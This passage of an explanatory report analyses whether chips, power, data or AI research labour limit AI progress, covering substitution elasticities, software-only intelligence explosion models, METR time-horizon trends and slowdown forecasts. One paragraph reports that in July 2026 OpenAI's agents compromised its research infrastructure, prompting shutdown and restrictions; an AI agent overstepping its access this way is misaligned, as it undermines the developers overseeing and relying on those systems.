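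Whether data or power binds first depends on what counts as data. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the text of the indexed web alone would allow a training run of 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, less than half its middle estimate for power, so text would run out first. Power binds before data in the study only because the study also counts images and video as data, and it remains unclear how much a language model can learn from them. The method also treats a shortage of text as an absolute ceiling, although developers can repeat text or enlarge the model and accept a smaller gain.

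Most of the remaining disagreement comes from assumptions about funding, because Nesov and Epoch AI roughly agree on what compute will cost. If training systems keep getting faster at the rate Nesov found, the $770 billion system projected for 2030 could perform about 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP in three and a half months. That is $110 billion per 10²⁹ FLOP, close to Epoch AI's $100 billion. But if nobody will pay more in 2030 than the $140 billion that Nesov considered barely plausible, money limits the largest run to about 1.3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, slightly below the middle estimate for power. With a budget of $250 billion, power would bind first.

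## Checking whether research effort can replace scarce compute or data

A shortage of chips or text slows progress less if developers can make up for it in another way. If a lack of electricity halved the compute for a training run, a new method with a compute multiplier of 2 would cancel the loss. Developers need researchers to think of such methods and compute to test them. AI systems now do part of the researchers' work, so research labour could become plentiful while chips stay scarce. How much that would help depends on how well labour can replace compute in research.

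### The elasticity of substitution

Economists express how easily one input can replace another as a number, the elasticity of substitution, σ. Let K be the compute used for experiments, L the amount of research labour, and F the research effort that they produce together. The constant-elasticity (CES) production function is

F = [γ × K^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

where γ is the weight of compute, between 0 and 1. At σ = 1 the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1 − γ). Doubling both inputs always doubles F, so σ matters only when one input grows faster than the other.

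Suppose a developer starts with K = L = 1 and γ = 0.5, then gets ten times as much labour but keeps the same number of chips. If the inputs substitute well, with σ = 2, research effort rises to (0.5 + 0.5 × √10)² = 4.3. If they substitute poorly, with σ = 0.5, it rises only to 1/(0.5 + 0.5/10) = 1.8.

| σ | Twice the labour | 10 times | 100 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.46 | 4.3 | 30 | No ceiling |
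| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 10 | No ceiling |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| Near 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When σ is below 1, a fixed stock of chips limits research effort, but the limit can be high. At σ = 0.8, a developer could still increase its effort 16-fold through labour alone. The table also shows why σ is hard to measure, since doubling labour gives almost the same result at σ = 0.8 as at σ = 2, and the results differ clearly only after a very large increase in labour.

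Research effort can also relieve a shortage of data, by finding ways to learn more from each token or by building tasks that a program can grade. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats data as a direct input to a model's capabilities, and compute for experiments as a way to help researchers find better algorithms. Relieving one shortage can worsen another, as when ensembles and synthetic data reduce the need for human-written text but use more compute.

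### Estimates from AI companies' spending

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the choices of four companies: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They assumed that each company picks the cheapest mix of staff and compute for the research it wants to do. If w is the wage and r the price of compute, the CES function then implies

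ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

When compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, a company uses ten times as much compute per employee if σ = 1 and a hundred times as much if σ = 2.

The data contain 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each for one company in one year. Headcounts come from the business database PitchBook, wages from financial statements and job advertisements, and compute prices from the cost of renting chips. The estimate of σ was 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which would make labour a very good substitute for compute.

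Whitfill and Wu then tried a second specification. A method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, so researchers may need experiments close to the size of the largest models. They replaced K with the number of such experiments that a company could afford,

E = x × (research compute)/(training compute)

where x measures how far researchers can extrapolate. If an experiment at a thousandth of full size is reliable, x is 1,000. This time σ came out at −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, where extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

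The answers differ because the price of each operation fell greatly relative to wages, while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose. The largest models grew so quickly that experiments near their scale became more expensive even though each operation was cheaper.

| Sample or method | σ with compute | σ with frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
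| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe these results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is on the other side of 1. The difference hardly matters in the short run. With γ = 0.5, ten times the labour would raise research effort 2.9-fold at σ = 0.89 and 3.2-fold at σ = 1. It matters more for claims about growth that continues indefinitely, because at σ = 0.89 adding labour alone would raise research effort by at most about 325-fold.

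The weakest data is on research compute. Whitfill and Wu relied on a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate, which uses raw compute, has better data. But accounting for training compute lowered σ from 2.58 to about zero, and it should have left σ unchanged if raw compute were the right input.

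### Software progress on fixed hardware

Tom Davidson and colleagues at Forethought argue that automated researchers could speed up software progress even if nobody built another chip. Once AI can do a researcher's job, better software lets the same chips run more or better automated researchers, who then improve the software again. If each round of improvement comes faster than the last, the result is a software-only intelligence explosion.

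Whitfill and Wu put this argument into a formula. Let A be the quality of the software, H the number of human researchers, K_inf the compute that runs AI researchers, and c the compute that each one needs. Then

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ, with L = H + A × K_inf/c

Here θ is a constant, and λ, which is at most 1, accounts for effort wasted when many researchers work in parallel. The parameter φ describes how past progress affects the next improvement. When φ is below 1, each further percentage gain takes more effort than the last.

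As the software improves, AI researchers come to outnumber people and L grows in proportion to A. If σ is above 1, F eventually grows in proportion to A too, so dA/dt grows as A^(φ + λ) and the growth rate of A as A^(φ + λ − 1). That growth rate rises over time only if φ + λ is greater than 1. For φ below 1, this means λ/(1 − φ) is greater than 1. That ratio is the number of times software quality doubles, in the long run, for each doubling of research effort.

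| Elasticity | Condition for sustained acceleration |
|---|---|
| σ above 1 | φ + λ > 1 |
| σ equal to 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 |
| σ below 1 | φ > 1 |

If φ = 0.5 and λ = 0.6, for example, the sum is 1.1 when σ is above 1, and once AI does nearly all the research, each doubling of software quality takes about 7% less time than the one before. With σ = 1 and γ = 0.45, the sum is only 0.83, and each doubling takes about an eighth longer than the one before. So with the same φ and λ, software progress can speed up or slow down depending on σ. When σ is below 1, progress can accelerate only under conditions where it would do so even with a fixed number of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible. They cite an earlier survey that found φ + λ > 1 possible, on mixed evidence.

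Automation could still give a large one-time boost below the threshold. With σ = 1, γ = 0.45 and λ = 0.6, ten times the labour multiplies the pace of software progress by 10^(0.55 × 0.6), or 2.1. If methods had been cutting the compute needed for a given result threefold a year, they would now cut it about tenfold a year, at least until ideas became harder to find. This boost may matter more than the threshold for forecasts of only a few years.

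The formula leaves out two difficulties. AI systems that do research run on chips that could otherwise run experiments, so a developer with fixed hardware has to divide it between them. AI may also remain unable to do some research tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as many tasks that are poor substitutes for one another, so the ones only humans can do limit overall progress. Better AI then helps by doing more research per unit of compute and by reducing the share of tasks that only humans can do. The model deliberately omits shortages of compute for training and experiments, so it can't show whether they would stop the acceleration.

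### Improvements that need more compute to pay off

Most of the software progress that Gundlach and colleagues measured came from methods that save more compute at larger scales, and compute was growing enormously at the time. A forecaster who assumes the same rate of progress on fixed hardware would therefore overestimate future gains.

Scale also affects which methods researchers notice. Forethought points out that a new method has to beat a carefully tuned older one, which is easier when the experiment is large enough to show the new method's advantage. Extra compute then partly substitutes for good judgement. Training models to reason may depend on scale in a similar way, because a model has to solve some problems before training can reinforce the successes, and small models stop improving sooner. Forethought considers this kind of scale dependence likely but finds no conclusive evidence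 for it.

The same observation can support the opposite conclusion. Forethought suggests imagining a separate pool of possible improvements at each level of compute, available only once training runs are large enough. Forecasters can then learn little from past discoveries about how many improvements remain in a newly opened pool. If hardware stopped growing after runs had reached 10³² FLOP, automated researchers might find many methods that were useless at 10²⁷ FLOP. Even if growth stopped at today's level, they would have about a billion times the 10¹⁸ FLOP at which Forethought estimated slower progress.

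Automated researchers would still have to test ideas without a full frontier run for each one. They could choose experiments more carefully and test more ideas on small models. This would raise x in the second specification, which Whitfill and Wu hold constant. Raising x from 1,000 to 10,000 would help as much as having ten times the chips for experiments. If hardware were frozen, final training runs would also stop growing, so near-frontier experiments would no longer need more compute every year.

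However, human researchers have often drawn wrong conclusions from small experiments, because some methods lose much of their advantage at larger scales while others gain. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether AI can learn to predict from small experiments which methods will work at full scale.

### Faster progress inside AI companies

By late 2026, AI was doing enough research for outsiders to look for an effect on the pace of progress. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October, reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates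 Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main estimates, which are based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch AI index that combines many tests.

| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main benchmark estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With other developers' models included | 1.4 times |
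| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, possibly 1.3 or 3 |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later acceleration, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. The benchmarks are also becoming less informative as models approach the maximum score.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. Readers can't fully check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster.

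Anthropic has also measured how much of its research AI performs. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish this figure and two others. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude either led or collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

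Anthropic produced these figures by collecting about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorting them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude grader rated how automated it was. The ratings therefore depend on a model's judgement of its own role. A rising share of AI-led work also doesn't show how much faster the research went, since people may have handed over the easiest tasks first.

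In November, a second report in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) series put the unaided success rate of the company's agents in October at 46% for research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by task. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of the time at writing inference code, the software that runs finished models.

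OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported in September that agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. People still stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny part of the agents' output. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks, along with compute.

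### How much of the speed-up came from compute

Both companies were rapidly increasing their spending on compute, so none of these gains happened on fixed hardware. OpenAI reported that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, as use of its coding agent grew. It added that its available compute had also grown significantly since 2025.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. But training compute was still growing and contributed to progress in both periods. If it had provided half of the earlier progress and kept contributing at the same rate, software progress would have to triple for total progress to double. Compute for experiments could also have grown faster, even if training compute did not.

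Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that it probably did. The argument uses the formula

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

where compute means the compute for testing ideas. If AI makes researchers twice as productive, they have twice as many ideas to test, and the company has a strong incentive to double the compute for testing them. Progress then doubles, with labour responsible for 55% of the gain, measured in logarithms, and compute for 45%. Applied to METR's 80%, this split leaves AI with 44% of the acceleration and gives 36% to compute.

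Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives instead of measuring it. If Anthropic had to take chips away from paying customers, it may have added less compute, and AI would account for more of the acceleration. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, quotes one researcher in METR's interviews who described being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute". That fits the view that the two inputs work best together.

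The formula also shows how much more productive AI would have to make researchers to speed up software progress. Without extra compute for experiments, labour would have to grow by a factor of 2^(1/0.55), or 3.5, to double progress, and by a factor of 7.4 to triple it. If compute grew by the same factor as labour, doubling both would double progress and tripling both would triple it.

Estimates of the labour gain are rough. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output, based on an eightfold rise in the code Anthropic staff merged each day. Kwa assumed that the code was as good as before, and some colleagues disagree with the conclusion. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt considered a fourfold gain very unlikely at the time, meaning AI help as valuable as having every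 technical employee work four hours for each hour at their desk. If the actual gain was closer to twofold than sevenfold, extra compute for experiments probably explains a good part of the acceleration.

The source of the speed-up also matters for Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration requires progress at twice the earlier rate, plausibly because of AI rather than more compute or other inputs. Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed it even with its mid-July models. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

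Cotra also calculated that superintelligence could arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic could buy more chips during that year, so METR's finding doesn't show what would happen without them. A doubling of speed is also equally consistent with a one-time boost from better tools and with the start of a sustained acceleration.

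### Experiments that could settle the question

A developer could test the two views by giving research teams different amounts of AI labour and the same amount of compute. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to measure σ. In one design, the developer randomly assigns similar projects to four groups. One group works as usual, one gets ten times as much AI labour, one gets ten times as much compute for experiments, and one gets both. The developer then measures the compute multiplier of the methods each group finds.

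With γ = 0.5, ten times the labour should raise research effort 4.3-fold if σ is 2 and 1.8-fold if σ is 0.5. A trial that only doubled the labour would reveal little, because the increases would be 1.46-fold and 1.33-fold, and ordinary variation between projects could easily hide the difference. For the same reason, we can't determine σ from Anthropic's acceleration, even if AI caused all of it.

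The chips that run the agents have to count towards each group's compute, or the group with more AI labour will also get more hardware. The developer should then try the best methods in much larger training runs, because a group limited to small experiments might find many improvements that disappear at scale. To learn whether growth could pass the threshold, the developer would have to repeat the trial over several rounds, letting each group use its own improvements and checking whether the next ones take longer to find.

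In the summer of 2026, OpenAI came close to a natural experiment in doing research with less compute. On 20 July, after agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down the service that its training runs relied on, then restored it with new restrictions. Compute for reinforcement learning fell sharply. On 7 August it restricted its Astra model further, and in the following week the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59%. But researchers' moves to other models offset about 85% of that decline. The episode is therefore better evidence of how easily compute moves between projects than of how research fares with less of it. The restrictions also disrupted the researchers' own work, so even a clear drop in progress would have had more than one possible cause.

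Epoch AI expects leading developers' compute to depend more closely on world chip production once they use a much larger share of it. This could create a longer, unplanned test if their compute then grows more slowly while AI labour keeps increasing. Software progress could stay fast or speed up if that labour substitutes well for compute, but it would slow along with compute growth if researchers need more large experiments to make use of the labour.

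## Converting slower input growth into slower capability growth

To predict when progress will slow, a forecaster needs both forecasts of chips, power and data and an estimate of how much a given fall in input growth would slow capability growth. Most attempts at that estimate measure capability by time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes at a stated success rate.

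### How METR measures time horizons

METR tests models on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It measures the length of most tasks by paying experts to do them and averaging the times of the successful attempts. It then fits a curve to each model's results to estimate the chance of success at each task length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%. The 80% horizon is shorter, because models succeed more often on short tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the AI works on the tasks. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

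METR's first study, in 2025, found that the longest 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and found faster recent growth.

| Period | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, expanded tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

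Part of the difference comes from the choice of tasks. The new task set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the line between them steeper.

Growth rates are more reliable than the time horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

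The newest models are the hardest to measure. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for five of those. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable on this set of tasks. In November 2026 it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. The full title adds that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

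### From compute growth to horizon growth

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derived the rule that time horizons grow in proportion to R&D compute. Let Y be the 50% time horizon, C the training compute, E the compute for experiments, and A the accumulated compute multiplier, so that A × C is effective compute. Let g with a subscript be a continuous yearly growth rate, so compute that grows 3.5-fold a year has g = ln 3.5 ≈ 1.25.

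The first assumption is that the time horizon depends only on effective compute:

Y = F(A × C)

If a 1% rise in effective compute lengthens the horizon by γ%, then

g_Y = γ × (g_C + g_A)

The second assumption describes how research improves A:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

A positive β means that each further percentage gain takes more research than the last, and λ measures how much extra experiments help. Dividing both sides by A gives g_A ∝ E^λ/A^β. This growth rate can be steady only if E^λ and A^β grow equally fast, so that λ × g_E = β × g_A. In the long run, therefore,

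g_A = (λ/β) × g_E

Labour doesn't appear in this equation, so adding researchers, whether people or AI systems, would achieve nothing without more compute for experiments. This is the model's strongest assumption, and it rules out a software-only intelligence explosion. Whitfill and colleagues adopted it because they found it plausible and it simplifies the mathematics.

The third assumption is that training and experiments keep fixed shares of R&D compute, R. Both then grow at the rate g_R, and

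g_Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g_R

OpenAI's R&D compute and METR's time horizons both grew at nearly constant rates until 2025. The equation can match that history only if γ was constant too, which means that F is a power law. If γ also stays constant in future, the unknown parameters cancel out:

future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth / past compute growth)

Halving the growth rate of compute would therefore halve the growth rate of time horizons.

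The steady trends can't show that compute caused the longer horizons, since developers were also hiring more people and spending more on data. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers to the model. They weight labour at 0.67 and compute at 0.33 in research, set λ/β at 0.95, and assume OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

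Labour matters more if the slowdown is deeper. If compute growth falls from 3.5-fold to 1.4-fold a year, horizon growth falls to 27% of its former rate in the version without labour and 38% in the version with it. By the same formula, research labour would have to grow about 10.6-fold a year to fully offset the slowdown. Hiring could never achieve that, but AI systems doing research might, if they can do the work without many more experiments.

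### The test on Llama and Qwen models

If γ is constant, models built with the same methods but different amounts of compute should lie on a straight line when time horizon is plotted against training compute on logarithmic scales. The slope should be the same for every set of methods. The team checked this on two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, less carefully than METR usually does, and estimated other horizons from scores on standard benchmarks.

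The 30 data points covered about four orders of magnitude in compute. A single slope explained 91% of the variation that remained after each combination of model family and benchmark had its own starting level. The lines flattened slightly at the top, possibly because Meta trained its small and large Llama models on the same amount of text, which was too little for the largest ones. Replacing each model's compute with the amount a well-balanced model would need to reach the same loss raised the explained variation to 95%.

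The slope was about 0.45, so ten times the training compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. Combined with METR's trend, this slope implies that better methods were worth a 3.5-fold increase in compute each year (95% interval 1.9 to 37). Unlike most estimates of software progress, this one includes gains from post-training.

The test uses only two model families, and Whitfill and colleagues don't regard it as decisive. It also covers only the first part of the argument, the link between effective compute and time horizon. A straight line would appear whether compute or labour limited the search for better methods.

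### Why delays grow with task length and reliability

The team estimated future compute from OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030, as reported in September 2025, and assumed that price-performance would keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate. Under these assumptions, compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Models would then reach a 50% success rate on one-month tasks in 2033, instead of in 2029 as the trend suggests. They would reach an 80% success rate on these tasks seven years later than the trend suggests.

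A calculation with one sudden slowdown explains the difference. If the horizon must double n more times after compute growth slows, then

delay = n × (new doubling time − old doubling time)

Suppose compute growth falls from 3.5-fold to 1.4-fold a year, roughly the drop that Nesov expected once budgets stop rising. A seven-month doubling time becomes

7 × ln 3.5 / ln 1.4 = 7 × 1.253 / 0.336 = 26 months

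Each doubling now takes 19 months longer than before. The delays below assume that the 50% horizon is 16 hours when the slowdown begins and that the 80% horizon is a fifth of that.

| Milestone | Doublings still needed | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| One-week task (40 hours) at 50% | 1.3 | 2.1 years |
| One-month task (167 hours) at 50% | 3.4 | 5.4 years |
| One-month task at 80% | 5.7 | 9.1 years |

The slowdown causes longer delays for milestones with longer tasks or higher reliability, because more of the doublings needed to reach them happen after it begins. It doesn't delay milestones that models reach before then.

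The new doubling times are proportionally shorter if we use METR's faster recent trends. The table also includes two milder slowdowns. In one, inputs grow 2.5-fold a year, matching growth in world chip sales in late 2026. In the other, they grow 1.7-fold a year, the growth in new chips that SemiAnalysis's revised spending forecast implies for the end of the decade.

| Doubling time with compute growing 3.5-fold | At 2.5-fold | At 1.7-fold | At 1.4-fold |
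|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months (since 2019) | 9.6 months | 16.5 months | 26 months |
| 4.3 months (since 2023) | 5.9 months | 10.2 months | 16 months |
| 2.9 months (since 2024) | 4.0 months | 6.9 months | 10.9 months |

Based on the trend since 2024, horizons would still double every 11 months even in the severe slowdown. But the formula should use past compute growth from the same years as the doubling time. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. Using fourfold growth instead of 3.5-fold raises the 11 months to 12 and the 16 months to almost 18.

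OpenAI's plans imply little slowing before 2028. Epoch AI calculates that if the company reached 12 gigawatts of data centre capacity by the end of 2027, its capacity would grow about 2.5-fold a year until then, compared with threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. If chips keep becoming 1.4 times as efficient each year, computing power would grow 3.5-fold a year instead of 4.2-fold, and the model's doubling time would lengthen by about 15%.

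The delays could be longer if the power law is wrong. The curve for the two model families still bent slightly after the adjustment for data, so Whitfill and colleagues also fitted a version in which γ falls as compute grows. In that version, the delay for one-week tasks at 50% rises from two years to seven, because each horizon takes more compute to reach and more of the progress toward it happens after compute growth has slowed.

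Equal multiples of the time horizon may not be equally difficult either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 26 AI models to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI depends on how long it takes a human. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, then rose by a nearly constant amount with each doubling of task length. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the fast growth in time horizons since 2023 came from crossing this easier range, since GPT-4's time horizon was about 3.5 minutes.

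That can't be the whole explanation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, already had a horizon of about an hour, and Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours a year later. Even at the low end of Opus 4.6's interval, the horizon grew more than fivefold, which is faster than the long-run trend.

### Faster progress with only slightly larger training runs

The years since 2025 have been a difficult test for the model. The largest known training run grew only about 1.7-fold a year between Grok 4 in mid-2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but the model uses all R&D compute, which grew much faster. If 3.5-fold annual compute growth gives a seven-month doubling time, fourfold growth in both training and experiment compute would give 6.3 months. If training compute grew 1.7-fold and only experiment compute grew fourfold, the doubling time would be 9.3 months. METR's trends since 2023 and since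 2024 are both faster than either estimate.

Until 2024, developers used most of their training compute for pretraining. Reasoning models then added much more reinforcement learning. They also use more compute per question because they write out long chains of reasoning before answering. Kourabi and Patel's account of OpenAI's long reliance on GPT-4o fits this change in how developers used compute.

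Reinforcement learning gets far less information from each operation than pretraining does. Every token of text provides a correction in pretraining, whereas a model in reinforcement learning may write 100,000 tokens and then receive one score. If that score is only a pass or fail, it carries at most one bit of information. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that reinforcement learning can be as much as a million times less efficient than pretraining by this measure. However, a bit about how to finish a programming task may be much more useful than a bit about the next word on a web page.

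In October 2025, Ord also compared the effects on performance. His rates imply that the following increases bring about the same gain.

| Use of compute | Increase needed for the same gain |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | 100-fold |
| Reasoning when the model answers | 1,000-fold |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,000,000-fold |

Ten times as much reinforcement learning is therefore worth about 3.2 times as much reasoning per answer, or 2.2 times as much pretraining.

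Reinforcement learning was attractive despite these returns because developers had used so little of it. If it starts at a millionth of the pretraining compute, a developer can scale it up a millionfold and only double the total cost of training. Achieving the same gain through pretraining would take a hundred times the pretraining compute. Ord estimated that developers had already scaled up reinforcement learning by roughly this much by late 2025. A second millionfold increase would multiply the cost of training by about a million.

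From then on, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the whole training budget. If that budget grows 3.5-fold a year, the extra reinforcement learning adds as much capability as a 1.5-fold yearly increase in pretraining would, compared with a 1.12-fold increase if the budget grows 1.4-fold a year. Developers would also need a growing supply of suitable tasks.

Longer reasoning is limited partly by cost. A developer pays for training once but for reasoning at every use, so a thousandfold increase in reasoning makes each answer a thousand times as expensive. Ord found that some models' hourly costs were already close to those of human workers. More reasoning also can't make up for a weak model on hard tasks. In METR's 2025 tests, GPT-4o levelled off at a time horizon of about ten minutes however many tokens it used, while GPT-5 reached more than two hours.

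The input in Whitfill and colleagues' forecasting model excludes the compute that AI models use after training, but METR lets AI models reason at length while it measures their horizons. Some of the growth in horizons may therefore come from compute that the forecasting model doesn't count.

If Ord is right, part of the recent speed-up is temporary. *METR Time Horizons* made the same argument after METR's January update, and expected growth to return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of compute spending. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) had already noted modest returns. Greenblatt had thought that a large increase in reinforcement learning might bring eight-hour horizons by August 2025, but GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours, and growth that year was only about 50% faster than the historical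 rate.

Progress has not yet slowed. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's November update found some capabilities still improving exponentially. Reinforcement learning may have had more room to grow than Ord thought, or its returns may be better than the early data suggested. Developers may also have found better ways to use it, and AI systems now help with the research.

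If AI labour has contributed much, the assumption that only compute limits research is wrong, at least for now. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) argues that more labour produced the roughly twofold speed-up at Anthropic before compute became a bottleneck, and that this rules out the strongest version of the assumption. But Anthropic was adding chips at the same time, and Tadepalli attributes much of the gain to them. Davidson accepts that a compute shortage could still slow research later, especially if many new methods work only in larger training runs.

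### Benchmark tasks and everyday work

Reinforcement learning has helped most with tasks that a program can grade, like METR's, so time horizons may overstate how much it has helped with work in general. In the November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

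Developers' internal records support the same conclusion. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the time horizons that forecasters infer from benchmark scores with OpenAI's and Google's figures for their own work. For the same models, the inferred 80% horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The inferred horizon for the best models of September 2026 was 26.7 hours, or 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, which works out at about 12 minutes.

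The choice of starting point can matter as much as the compute forecast. A 133-fold difference in starting point is about seven doublings. Those would take two and a half years at METR's doubling time since 2023, but more than nine years if compute growth fell to 1.4-fold a year.

Naam's comparison has weaknesses. The inferred horizons come from a general index of benchmarks, not from direct measurements on METR's tasks. Some of the tasks staff gave agents may have been impossible, which would lower the internal figures. Anthropic, which may be ahead, has not published comparable data. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied, which suggests that growth rates differ as well as starting points.

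### How long a slowdown takes to appear

The model of Whitfill and colleagues has no delay, so horizon growth slows as soon as compute growth does. They acknowledge that developers need time to train and release models, and that software progress takes time to settle at its new rate. They treat these delays as short because compute has been growing so quickly. After a severe slowdown, however, the adjustment would take years because compute would be growing more slowly.

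The model's own equation for research gives the length of the delay. Since g_A ∝ E^λ/A^β, the growth rate of software changes at the rate

d(ln g_A)/dt = λ × g_E − β × g_A

When compute growth falls, the first term shrinks immediately, but g_A declines only gradually as the easier improvements run out. The figures below assume λ = 0.6 and λ/β = 0.95, with compute growth again falling from 3.5-fold to 1.4-fold a year.

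| Time since compute growth fell | Doubling time of horizons |
|---|---|
| Before the fall | 7 months |
| Immediately after | 11 months |
| 2.3 years | 18 months |
| 5 years | 22 months |
| Eventually | 26 months |

The growth rate of software takes 2.3 years to halve, so the immediate slowdown comes from training compute. Developers could postpone this slowdown for a year or two by using a larger share of their chips for the largest training run.

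A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov's post on compute growth, guessed a similar figure. They thought, with low confidence, that if all growth in compute and hiring stopped, the rate of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve. Companies would adapt by making better use of the staff and chips they had. Developers also need time to learn how to run much larger training runs, so they would still be gaining some benefits from past growth. If compute growth slowed greatly by 2029, the commenter didn't expect progress to be obviously slower until around 2031 or 2032.

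A forecaster who sees no slowdown in 2029 therefore shouldn't conclude that compute no longer matters. The lag also complicates the test on recent years, because some of the progress in 2026 may come from experiments that developers ran and chips they added in 2024 and 2025.

### The AI Futures Model

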